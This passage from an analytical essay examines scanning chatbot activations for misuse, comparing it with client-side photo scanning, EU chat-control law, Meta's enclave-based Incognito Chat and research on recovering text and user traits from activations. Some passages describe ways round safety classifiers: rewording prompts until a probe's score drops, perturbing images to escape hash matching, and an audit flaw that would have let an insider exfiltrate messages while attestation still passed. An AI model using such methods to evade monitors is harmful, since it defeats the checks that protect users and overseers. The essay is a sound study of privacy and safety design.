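A company that has already built a scanner can no longer tell a government that the job is impossible, and changing the list of what it scans for takes much less work than building a system. This makes it plausible that governments would demand wider scanning, although how far the demands would go depends on the country. That is still a forecast, and a government can order a company to build a scanner even if none exists. Courts can also strike down surveillance laws, as the European Court of Justice did with a 2006 directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications.

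#### Errors at scale

Messaging services carry billions of messages a day, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false flags. Abelson and colleagues expect some groups to be wrongly flagged more often than others. If a filter's word list includes Albanian slang for drugs and guns, but its developers had little innocent Albanian text for training the filter, it will probably flag too many Albanian speakers. An attacker could also frame somebody by sending them harmless-looking pictures that match a scanner's list of prohibited images.

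To guard against errors, Apple's design required 30 matches, a check of the matching images with a second, secret hash, and then review by a person. This is a good safeguard for hash matching, but the threshold helps much less with a classifier that makes mistakes more often. If a classifier wrongly flagged one photo in a thousand, a person with 30,000 innocent photos would have about an even chance of reaching 30. Apple's 2023 letter also mentions that other companies' scanners had caught people for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

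#### Evasion

Offenders could get around a phone scanner by turning off iCloud Photos or switching to another app. They could also alter their images. *Bugs in Our Pockets* describes an experiment in which Jain and colleagues found nearly invisible changes that let 99.9% of their test images escape detection. Loosening the match enough to catch the altered copies would produce far too many flags for people to review. Apple's system would also have missed videos, which had made up most abuse material for years.

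Some of these weaknesses result from the safeguards. A threshold of 30 images protects innocent users but also leaves an offender with 20 undetected. Anderson argues more generally that the measures needed to prevent abuse of a scanner make it a poor tool for the police.

Many offenders are careless, however. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in a single year, even though its scanning was publicly known. Evasion is therefore a good reason to doubt that a scanner would catch organised, technically skilled groups, but it could still catch other offenders. The number of reports doesn't show how large the benefit is because, as Abelson and colleagues complain, there are no proper statistics on how many lead to investigations or convictions.

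### Where European law stands

The European Union has been arguing about most of these premises since 11 May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation that opponents call "Chat Control". It would have required companies to be able to recognise known abuse images and, in its more ambitious version, new ones. In the proposal, the Commission praised end-to-end encryption and didn't mention client-side scanning. Abelson and colleagues point out that client-side scanning would have been the only way for an encrypted service to comply without giving up its encryption.

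The regulation is still not law. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, dropped the explicit duty to scan from its negotiating position in November 2025, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Opponents thought the new text would still pressure companies into "voluntary" scanning. In June 2026, the main dispute between the Council and the European Parliament was whether services may choose to scan all users or must scan those under suspicion, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the regulation, reported in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) that talks on 29 September ended without a deal.

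In the meantime, companies that scan messages depend on a temporary rule. Since December 2020, EU law has protected the confidentiality of messaging services and webmail as it does for telephone calls, so a company needs an exemption to look for abuse material. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after negotiations to extend it failed on 16 March (Agence Europe, 2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that the head of Europol, the EU police agency, expressed grave concern.

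The gap lasted more than three months. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved an amended replacement on 9 July. The member states then adopted it, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It applies until 3 April 2028.

The new exemption excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" apply the exclusion to client-side scanning, which searches a message before the phone encrypts it. The EU therefore permits voluntary scanning on servers but doesn't extend that permission to scanning on the phone for messages that the phone will encrypt.

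Companies that use the exemption must meet conditions that address several of the six premises. Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to determine what a message is about. A person must confirm any newly discovered image or suspected grooming of a child before the company reports it. Companies must tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain. They can keep data on suspected cases for at most 12 months and must publish their error rates every year.

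This history is some evidence that scanning doesn't always expand, since the member governments dropped the scanning requirement they had first considered. But they did so after more than three years of public opposition, and no large company was already running a phone scanner that the governments could have extended.

### Which premises need a phone

Only some of the six premises would lose their force if the scanner ran on a company's server and the company could already read the content.

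| Premise | What depends on the device or encryption | What applies to any mass scan |
|---|---|---|
| Searches everyone | Nothing | The whole premise |
| Searches a private place | Nearly the whole premise | Only the feeling of being watched |
| Targets can change unseen | Nothing; a copy on the phone even lets outsiders inspect the code | The whole premise |
| States demand new targets | How much a demand could reach, such as private notes and unshared photos | The demand itself |
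| Errors harm innocent people | Extra chances for attackers to study the scanner and plant material | Errors, and their number at scale |
| Offenders evade the scan | Extracting the scanner and testing images against it in private | Altering content by trial and error, or moving to another service |

Apple's 2023 letter supports this division. In it, Apple warned that scanning "every user's privately stored iCloud content" would give data thieves new ways in, could lead to wider surveillance and could harm innocent people. None of these objections depends on the scanner being on a phone.

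Even the premise about private places may depend less on the hardware than the table suggests, because Abelson and colleagues define a "client" broadly enough to include a private online backup.

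## Whether it matters where the scan runs

The second premise against client-side scanning is that it searches a place where users were promised nobody would look. An ordinary chatbot service makes no such promise, and a probe gives the provider no access it didn't already have. The premise could still apply, depending on what else a chatbot leads its users to expect.

### The provider's place in the conversation

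The best defence of activation scanning is that a chatbot's provider is one of the two parties to the conversation. If a stranger asks a locksmith how to get through a neighbour's front door, the locksmith can work out what the stranger is after and decline to help without conducting a search, because the stranger put the question to him. Users likewise send their words to the provider on purpose, and the activations are by-products of computing the answer on the provider's own servers. Checking them looks more like quality control than like a search of the customer. WhatsApp, by contrast, only carries messages between other people, so scanning those messages brings in an outsider.

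Several complaints about phone scanners don't apply to a probe that runs on the provider's servers. The probe puts no new software on anyone's phone for hackers to attack, can't reach photos or notes the user never sent, and doesn't work around any encryption.

Many users don't feel that they are talking to a company. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) lists health issues, loan details and career advice among the things people bring to chatbots. Some people treat a chatbot like a diary, which no one else reads, and others treat it like a doctor, who owes them confidentiality. If a chatbot is like a diary, any scan intrudes. But a doctor hears everything the patient says, and medical confidentiality has limits. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the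 intended victim. The comparison with a doctor therefore supports confidentiality with an exception for grave danger, and a provider could fairly say that a weapons probe is meant to detect that kind of danger.

A company can promise privacy through design, rather than just leaving users to expect it, even if its terms of service let it read conversations. A button marked "temporary chat" suggests that the words will vanish. According to Christakis and Swire's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), a legal analysis of private chatbots, OpenAI receives such chats in readable form and can keep them for up to 30 days for safety monitoring. Where a company places a chatbot can also imply a promise. Christakis argues that a chatbot inside an encrypted messenger inherits the messenger's commitments, and that sending its conversations to the provider in readable form weakens the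 platform in a way users may not notice. These implied promises deserve real weight because the company chose the label and the setting and benefits from the trust they create.

### What would count as a breach

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, helps to identify which uses of a probe would break such a promise. She set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). People have privacy, she argues, when information about them flows appropriately, and each social setting has its own norms about what is appropriate. A flow has five elements: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). A practice that changes one of these against the setting's norms breaches privacy, at least on the face of it, though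 its defenders can still argue that it serves the setting's purposes and values better than the old norms did.

A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem hasn't agreed that an employer may know. Similarly, the provider's ability to read the conversation anyway shows only that information may flow from the user to the provider on certain terms, and any other flow is still open to question.

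A farm worker might ask a chatbot whether his tremor could come from the insecticide he sprays. He is both the sender and the subject of the information, the recipient is the provider's software, and the type is health information. The terms are roughly that the software will use the information to answer him. Applying Nissenbaum's account to probes takes some judgement, because she developed it years before today's chatbots, which are too new to have settled norms.

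### An ordinary cloud chatbot

Many insecticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents such as sarin, so a probe for chemical weapons might give the worker's question a high score. Suppose the probe flags the question, but a text classifier clears it and the worker gets his answer. The recipient hasn't changed, because the provider's software was already processing his words. The scan has created a new label that marks the question as a possible weapons request, but the system has used the label only to decide whether to answer. That use is close to the terms on which the worker sent his question. If the provider then discards the label, it is hard to find a breach of those terms.

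A privacy breach is much easier to find if an employee reads the conversation, since that adds a recipient the worker probably didn't have in mind. Plain notice that this happens in rare, serious cases might make it acceptable. Storing the scan's label under the worker's name and treating his later questions with more suspicion would change the terms on which he shared the information. Telling his employer or the police would change both the terms and the recipient. If the provider trained another probe to pick out users who seem ill and sold advertising based on the result, that would be a breach even if no human ever looked at a conversation.

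One weakness of contextual integrity is that, if norms come from practice, a provider that scans everyone for long enough might create the norm that permits scanning. Nissenbaum's test of purposes and values partly guards against this. For example, people describe symptoms to a chatbot to get help, and they would do so less freely if the provider might keep a record of every odd question.

Ordinary cloud scanning is therefore closer in substance to the photo scanning that companies have long done on their own servers than to client-side scanning. Any breach it causes would be just as much a breach if a text classifier had produced the flag.

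### A business promised that nothing is retained

Suppose a law firm buys access to a chatbot under a contract that bars the provider from retaining anything after it replies. The firm pastes in its clients' medical records and asks for a summary. The contract limits storage but may not mention scanning. The provider can run a probe without breaching the contract, because a system like Anthropic's keeps only one running number during the reply and can delete it at the end.

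Keeping a log entry, by contrast, breaks a promise to keep nothing, under any ordinary meaning of the word. An entry such as "Chemical weapons, 0.93, Tuesday 14:02", filed under the firm's account, is tiny, but it derives from the medical file of a client who never dealt with the provider. A provider would probably want an exception that lets it keep flagged text for investigation. That exception would most affect customers whose legitimate work resembles the detection target, such as toxicology laboratories and security firms, because a false positive would remove the protection they had paid for.

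Even so, a provider that breaks this contract has misused information it could already read. The firm can sue, but nothing about the servers prevents the breach. This case is closer to client-side scanning than the ordinary chatbot is, because the provider has made an explicit promise, but it differs from client-side scanning because the provider can still read the conversation.

### A chatbot its own provider can't read

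In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts the memory of one isolated part of the server, the enclave, and blocks access from the rest of the machine, so neither the operating system nor the company's administrators can read the conversation. The text is still readable inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a model needs full access to its inputs, since methods for computing on encrypted data were not yet practical at this scale. Cryptography also can't guarantee that a server deletes data, and *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) notes that in Apple's version, which dates from 2024, only software makes the servers delete a request after answering it.

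Activations exist inside an enclave just as they do on any other server, so a probe could score them there. The enclave adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that protecting the link between the processor and the graphics chip adds under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

Users need some way to know that they are talking to a real enclave with the right software in it, and attestation provides this. When the machine starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it loads, known as a measurement, and later signs a report containing it with a key specific to that chip. The report also includes a random number from the user's phone, so nobody can reuse an old one. If $B$ is the software, $m(B)$ its measurement and $\mathcal{L}$ a public log of approved measurements, the phone applies roughly this rule:

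$$\text{send the message} \iff \text{the signature is valid} \;\wedge\; m(B) \in \mathcal{L}$$

The rule identifies the software exactly, but *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that traditional attestation can certify only the software's identity. If $B$ contained a classifier that reported users to the police, the check would still pass as long as $B$ was in the log.

#### Meta's Incognito Chat, step by step

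On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its chatbot, Meta AI, inside an enclave. It was still rolling out in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). Christakis and Swire describe the design, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, gives more detail. The farm worker's question would travel like this:

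1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a genuine copy of WhatsApp is asking without showing whose it is.
2. The phone sends its request through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway receives the request without the address and picks a machine. This makes it hard for Meta to steer one person's chats to a machine it has tampered with.
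3. The chosen machine sends its attestation. The phone checks the measurements against a log kept by Cloudflare, a third company, and sends no content if they don't match.
4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the enclave hold. The enclave decrypts the question, and a Meta model, Muse Spark, writes the reply.
5. Safety classifiers inside the enclave check the exchange. If a score crosses the threshold, they can trigger a refusal, which the enclave encrypts and sends back like any other reply. Meta sees neither the question nor the verdict. It says it also hides the size of the traffic to the classifiers, because that could give the verdict away.
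6. The enclave clears its memory. The phone keeps the conversation so far and sends it again with the next message.

Meta describes the classifiers as models that classify their inputs, which suggests they are text classifiers rather than probes. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2 as one of them, but they rely on an older Meta page, so the live system may use something else. A probe would suit an enclave well because it doesn't require running a second language model inside it.

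Flags have consequences for users. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot first steers people towards helpful information, then refuses, and eventually stops interacting with them (TV20 Detroit, *WhatsApp rolls out incognito AI chats to protect user privacy*). The server stores nothing between requests, so it presumably detects repeated attempts from the history that the phone resends.

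This setup doesn't hide everything. For some features, Meta lets the phone connect directly to a machine once the relay has helped choose it, which can reveal the user's internet address. If the chatbot searches the web, the search terms leave the enclave in readable form. Each prompt can trigger up to five searches of at most 100 characters each, and Meta doesn't link them to the user's identity. Users can see the terms and turn searching off.

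Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited the system before launch, found more serious problems. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. In one, the enclave loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta fixed this flaw before launch. It resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unresolved. Outside researchers need to be able to reproduce the enclave's software to verify it, and Meta had made progress on this but hadn't fully achieved it. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can work for private AI but depend on getting hundreds of details right.

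#### A giant phone

With those caveats, the provider of an enclave makes the promise that the provider of an ordinary chatbot doesn't. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare the arrangement to an end-to-end encrypted channel between the user and the model. Cathcart's comparison bears even more directly on scanning. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* quotes him as saying "we're running a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode". If the enclave is like a phone, scanning inside it is like scanning on a phone. Abelson and colleagues' definition of a "client" supports this view, because it isn't tied to any hardware.

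The provider can no longer defend scanning by saying it could read everything anyway, because it has deliberately given up that ability. It is also harder to argue that the provider is a party to the conversation, since its model still takes part but the provider itself can no longer read what the user says.

### Liability and the encryption debate

Much of what the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire say about Incognito Chat is relevant to probes, though they don't discuss them. They note that lawsuits against chatbot companies, such as the April 2026 Tumbler Ridge wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, tend to depend on what the company knew or should have known. A provider that monitors conversations more carefully therefore creates better evidence for future plaintiffs. With an enclave, the provider has neither the records nor the knowledge, although plaintiffs could still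 argue that it should have known enough to act. Christakis and Swire expect fewer referrals and conclude that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company decides what its classifiers should catch.

This incentive seems especially strong for activation scanning. A provider that scores every token of every conversation could build up an unusually complete record of what it might have noticed, so it has a reason to delete the scores quickly or move the scan into an enclave. Either step would be good for users' privacy but would also make it harder to show that the provider had ignored a warning.

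Christakis and Swire then ask whether private chatbots start a new argument about encryption or continue the old one, and they give two reasons to call it new. Both follow from the provider running one end of the conversation. First, a government that wants access to a chatbot asks the company to stay able to read what users say to its own product, whereas with a messenger it asks the company to expose communications between other people. Second, the provider's model writes text that the provider can't inspect, which creates a gap in accountability that messengers don't have.

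This can be seen as the old argument because the dispute is again over a company making content unreadable to itself, when users have chosen that service and readable alternatives remain on the market. On this view, the decision in both settings depends on proportionality, meaning whether the help to investigators justifies the harm to the great majority of users, who are of no interest to the police. Christakis and Swire suggest that police often overstate how little they can see, since investigators can also draw on location records, device metadata and cloud backups.

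Both views seem partly right, depending on what the scan is used for. The provider's role as a party to the conversation matters a lot in deciding what its model may say. A company has good reason to stop its own product from explaining how to make sarin, just as the locksmith may refuse to answer. That role matters much less in deciding whether to report the user. The locksmith's right to refuse doesn't settle whether he should call the police, especially if he had told his customers he couldn't hear them.

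A company can also withdraw a promise of this kind. Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat. Meta said few people used the option.

### A model on the user's own phone

A small language model can run entirely on a phone, along with any probe that scores its activations. Running the probe there fits the plain definition of client-side scanning, and it could reach further than Apple's abandoned scanner, which was meant to check only photos being uploaded to Apple's cloud storage. An assistant that summarises notes and drafts replies computes activations for notes the owner never meant to send, and for messages from other people who never agreed to involve an AI.

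Yet a scan on the phone can be fairly harmless. WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which Meta (2026) introduced in a limited test in August, runs a classifier on the phone to check messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. The user has to turn it on, only the user sees a warning if a message looks like a scam, and the app reports nothing about the message unless the user chooses to. Scam Alert classifies messages rather than activations, but a probe could work on similar terms. If the farm worker's question set off a probe on his own phone and the model declined to answer, he would be annoyed, but nobody else would know. That is a product restriction, like the one that stops a colour copier from copying banknotes. With a few more lines of code, the phone could send the flagged question to the manufacturer, which would be client-side scanning in the fullest sense.

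Providers may have their own reasons to prefer running the scan in an enclave rather than on a phone. Someone who has the probe on their phone can privately test rewordings until the score drops, and can remove the probe if the model is one that anyone can download. In an enclave, the provider can keep the probe to itself.

### Whether the result gets out

These cases suggest that the destination of the result matters more than the location of the scan. Existing and abandoned systems cover most of the range:

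| What gets out | Example | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the encrypted reply | Incognito Chat's classifiers, as Meta describes them | Nothing about who triggered a refusal |
| Totals with random noise added | Scam Alert | Roughly how many warnings users saw and what they did next |
| Content that a user chooses to report | WhatsApp's reporting button | What that user sends |
| An automatic report above a threshold | Apple's abandoned photo scanner | The flagged content and whose account it came from |

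Activation scanning is effectively client-side scanning when the provider has promised that it can't read the conversation, but the scan still reports what it finds to the provider or someone else. An ordinary cloud chatbot doesn't qualify because its provider makes no such promise. Incognito Chat, if it works as Meta describes, doesn't qualify because it doesn't report what it finds to anyone. It can still refuse an innocent question, and its classifiers can still have the wrong targets.

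Supporters of automatic reports could answer that limiting what gets reported would expose very few people. Apple made a similar argument, but its design had a safeguard that would be hard to reproduce with a probe. Its threshold of 30 matches relied on false matches being independent, and a probe's scores within one conversation aren't independent. If the farm worker asks thirty follow-up questions about insecticides, the probe may be wrong thirty times for the same reason. If every flag produced a report, a large service with a system like Anthropic's could send out tens of thousands of reports a day.

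OpenAI may have to choose where to run its scans. In late 2025, while resisting the *New York Times*'s demand for 20 million user conversations in a copyright case, it wrote in a post that its long-term plans include client-side encryption for messages with ChatGPT, which would make conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". It also promised fully automated systems to detect safety problems. A few carefully vetted human reviewers might see a conversation, it said, but only in the gravest cases, for example if a life was in danger or a user was planning to hurt people or launch a cyberattack.

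These plans are in tension. If a reviewer can see a flagged conversation, that conversation was accessible to OpenAI, and the system would belong in the bottom row of the table with Apple's. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping the results inside an enclave, but then it would never learn about a user who is planning an attack. It could also tell users that the encryption has an exception. That would be more honest than calling the chats inaccessible, but the system would still amount to client-side scanning.

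In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI talk listed by the computing conference association USENIX, Tetali argues that encryption, enclaves and attestation can support strong safety measures "without making routine human access the default". That wording still allows non-routine human access. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because someone has to see the conversation to judge whether the flag was right. One option is to let the user decide whether to reveal it, as WhatsApp does with reports.

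A provider could use a software update to turn a scan that only refuses requests into one that reports them. Attestation offers some protection against this, but less against a change in what the scan detects. Meta says it will release the enclave's program code to eligible researchers, who could check it for new ways to send data out. But it keeps the models and their instructions private and publishes only their fingerprints, so researchers could see that Meta had replaced a classifier without being able to tell what the new one detects.

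## What activations reveal, and whether a machine reading them intrudes

Activation scanning, like client-side scanning on phones, searches everyone. Supporters of client-side scanning argue that this does little harm if the search reveals nothing about innocent people and nobody looks at their files. Whether that defence works for activation scanning depends on how much someone could learn from activations, and on whether a search by a machine alone is an intrusion.

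### Recovering a conversation from its activations

Activations can reveal the text a model processed, so a company would be wrong to treat them as anonymous technical data. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different texts almost certainly produce different activations in a standard language model. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact text from the activations.

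The proof compares two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the list of activations at the last token of $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$, the squared distance between the two lists is

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts are indistinguishable only if $h(\theta) = 0$. Because these models' operations are very smooth (real-analytic), $h$ is zero either for all parameters or only on an extremely thin set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that separate the two prompts. Training starts from random parameters, which have no chance of landing exactly on the thin set, and ordinary training steps don't move them onto it.

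A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so their program, SIPIT, can recover a text one token at a time. To recover "How do I reset the password on my router?", SIPIT would run possible first tokens through the model until "How" reproduced the first list of activations, then try tokens after "How", and so on. With OpenAI's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a ten-token question takes at most about two million trials, compared with about $10^{53}$ possible ten-token texts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it tries likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an old model, in an average of 28 seconds. It also made no errors on ten-token prompts with compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

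SIPIT needs the activations for every token at one layer, plus the model itself. In principle, the last token's activations are enough to identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. The models they inverted are also much smaller than the largest commercial ones. Someone who stole activations from a closed model would therefore have a harder time than the provider, which has everything SIPIT needs. But *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) presents attacks for both situations and tests them on sensitive material, including medical dialogues. Even when random noise added to the activations badly damaged the model's answers, an attack could still recover text with a very similar meaning to the original.

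In a later test on GPT-2, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% when the search considered more candidates. Most errors were on common function words, while the method recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker recovering a medical question this way might miss a "the" but would probably get the name of the disease. The method can also detect its own failures without access to the original text.

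Activations are not always invertible. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that many of a language model's internal operations lose information, so recovering the input from them can fail when the input is arbitrary numbers. Recovery works for restricted inputs such as language, so this limit doesn't protect users' conversations.

Stored activations should get the same protection as the conversation, because a provider that deletes a conversation but keeps its activations at every token hasn't really deleted it. Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection obligations should apply. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's view that a model's parameters aren't personal data. That view concerns traces of training data in the finished model, whereas activations encode what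 a particular user has just typed.

### What a model infers about its user

Activations can also make it easier to extract things the user never stated. The best-known early example is TalkTuner, a chatbot dashboard from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Its developers trained linear probes on an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, to identify a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using thousands of artificial conversations in which language models played users with known traits. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

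Those figures don't show what the probes detected. In a talk, TalkTuner co-author Viegas (2024) gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it might only have learned to associate the word "Rolls-Royce" with wealth.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training simple classifiers on the same conversations, using only patterns of words and letters and no language model. They came within two percentage points of TalkTuner's main probes on all four traits. Garg notes that this doesn't prove the model doesn't represent its user. The role-played users had been written to display their traits, so the test can't separate a model's inference from the wording. Still, someone profiling these users would have learned almost nothing more from the activations than from the text.

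Demographic profiling looks much harder on other data. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes to predict demographic traits from the activations of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. The Gemma probes' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, were mostly below 0.3. Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model working from the text, did better than always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. Ordinary chats may not contain enough evidence of these traits.

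A probe can do better if it is trained to predict the model's guess about the user, whether or not the guess is right. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 of the user's traits, including income, politics, emotional state and intent, and treated the probabilities it assigned to the answers as its "beliefs". Probes trained on activations from these conversations predicted the beliefs with F1 scores of about 0.7, compared with only about 0.4 on the same conversations for probes trained on artificial introductions in which users announced their traits.

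Many of these beliefs are probably wrong. With little evidence, all three models assumed by default that the user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence in most of these traits. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tracked how models represented their users over several rounds of conversation and found that stereotypes shape those representations.

Activations can reveal guesses that the model never writes down. Holmov and colleagues cite work by the research organisation Transluce, which found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it. A probe might detect inferences that someone reading only the transcript could miss.

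Holmov and colleagues found that the direction for malicious intent in the models' activations nearly coincided with the directions for hostility, distrust of AI and impatience with errors. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. The models' estimates of intent also affected whether they refused requests. If a misuse probe learned this shared direction, a rude or sceptical user could get a higher score than a polite one for the same innocent question. The study didn't test misuse probes, so this is only a possibility, but a provider could check for it fairly easily.

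### Turning activations into sentences

Each of these probes tests for one thing that its developers chose in advance. Newer methods are more flexible. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer plain-English questions about them. In principle, an investigator could ask one what a user does for a living without building an occupation probe.

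*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built at Anthropic, that describes activations without being given a question about them. A "verbalizer" takes the activations for one token and writes a description of them, and a "reconstructor" tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the finished systems captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it.

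In one case from Anthropic's testing, descriptions of a model's activations were useful for debugging the model but would have been worthless as a source of information about the user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

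The descriptions can also be wrong about the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often invent details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions, although the broad theme is usually right. They advise giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. In their tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that unsupported details increased, and proposes a training method that limits the growth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims and extended the method to use activations from several layers and tokens, but found that long training can make the descriptions worse at some auditing tasks. These results give reason to expect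 steady improvement, but the descriptions are not yet reliable enough to put in anyone's file.

The text is still a better source than the activations for learning about a user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their main tests of what the descriptions capture. Their method is most useful for finding what the model represents but leaves out of its output. They have already run it on real conversations, including some from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, to check whether Claude represented the conversations as possible tests.

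### Why this isn't mind-reading

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Even if that description is fair, it refers to Claude's thoughts rather than the user's.

If a farm worker asks about his tremor, someone with the activations and the model could recover his question exactly. They could also get a rough idea of what the model infers about him, perhaps that he is male, anxious and not very well paid. But no probe can discover what he is thinking, such as whether he plans to sue his employer or is asking on behalf of his brother, unless something in his words reveals it.

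Information theory makes the limit precise. Let $U$ be any fact about the user, $X$ the text that the model receives and $H$ the activations. The model computes $H$ from $X$ without any other access to the user, so

$$I(U;H) \le I(U;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells you about another. This is the data-processing inequality, which Garg also cites: processing a text can't add information about its author. If the text is exactly recoverable from the activations, the two sides are equal. $X$ does include everything the provider supplies, such as notes saved from earlier chats, so a chatbot with a memory may have much more to go on than the latest message.

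"Mind-reading" is also a harmful exaggeration because it makes a guess sound like proof of what the user intended. A high score for malicious intent shows that the activations resemble labelled examples, not that the user had a hidden plan.

The remaining worry is that personal data could be inferred, so that a user who has never mentioned politics is given a political label he can't see or correct. The problem isn't unique to activations, since a text classifier could produce the same label, but a provider that already runs a misuse probe could add a politics probe with very little extra work. Holmov and colleagues warn that their method could be misused for profiling and say that nobody should use its output to make decisions about individuals.

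People don't object to every inference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants were more curious than distressed. Most found at least one inference uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or because they didn't think the system should know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the provider using the inferences, but much less so with advertisers and outside apps. The study was small, and its participants were willing to share their chats with researchers. Its inferences were also meant for personalisation, and people might react differently to inferences that they are planning something dangerous.

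### When no person sees the result

The classic defence of machine searches comes from Richard Posner, then an American federal judge. He wrote in a 2005 newspaper article on government surveillance that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted and criticised in Healy, 2005, *Posner forgets himself*). He argued that a computer isn't sentient and that its initial sifting keeps people from seeing most of the data. A post on the blog TeachPrivacy describes the scope of his proposal as startling, since Posner wanted to collect people's communications whether or not anyone suspected them.

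In *Warshak v. United States*, an American appeals court panel similarly wrote that a computer scanning millions of emails for pornography or viruses doesn't invade anyone's privacy interest in the emails' content. The full court later vacated that opinion. A joke from the debate over Google's advertising in Gmail, recounted on the blog Freedom to Tinker, compared fear of a computer reading your email to "worrying about your dog seeing you naked". In a 2009 blog post, *Computer Processing and the Law*, Steven Bellovin, who later co-wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets*, asks whether it should matter that a computer rather than a person does the processing.

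The philosopher Kevin Macnish offers a more careful version of the idea in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). He imagines leaving his diary in a café and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. He panics, but the stranger explains that she kept it shut. Macnish concludes that he lost control of the diary but lost no privacy, because nobody read it. By the same reasoning, a government that collects people's messages without looking at them doesn't violate their privacy.

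Macnish doesn't think this makes mass collection acceptable. Losing control of information leaves people vulnerable, and he thinks this can do more harm than an actual privacy violation. Someone who can't tell whether the diary has been read would be wise to act as if it has been.

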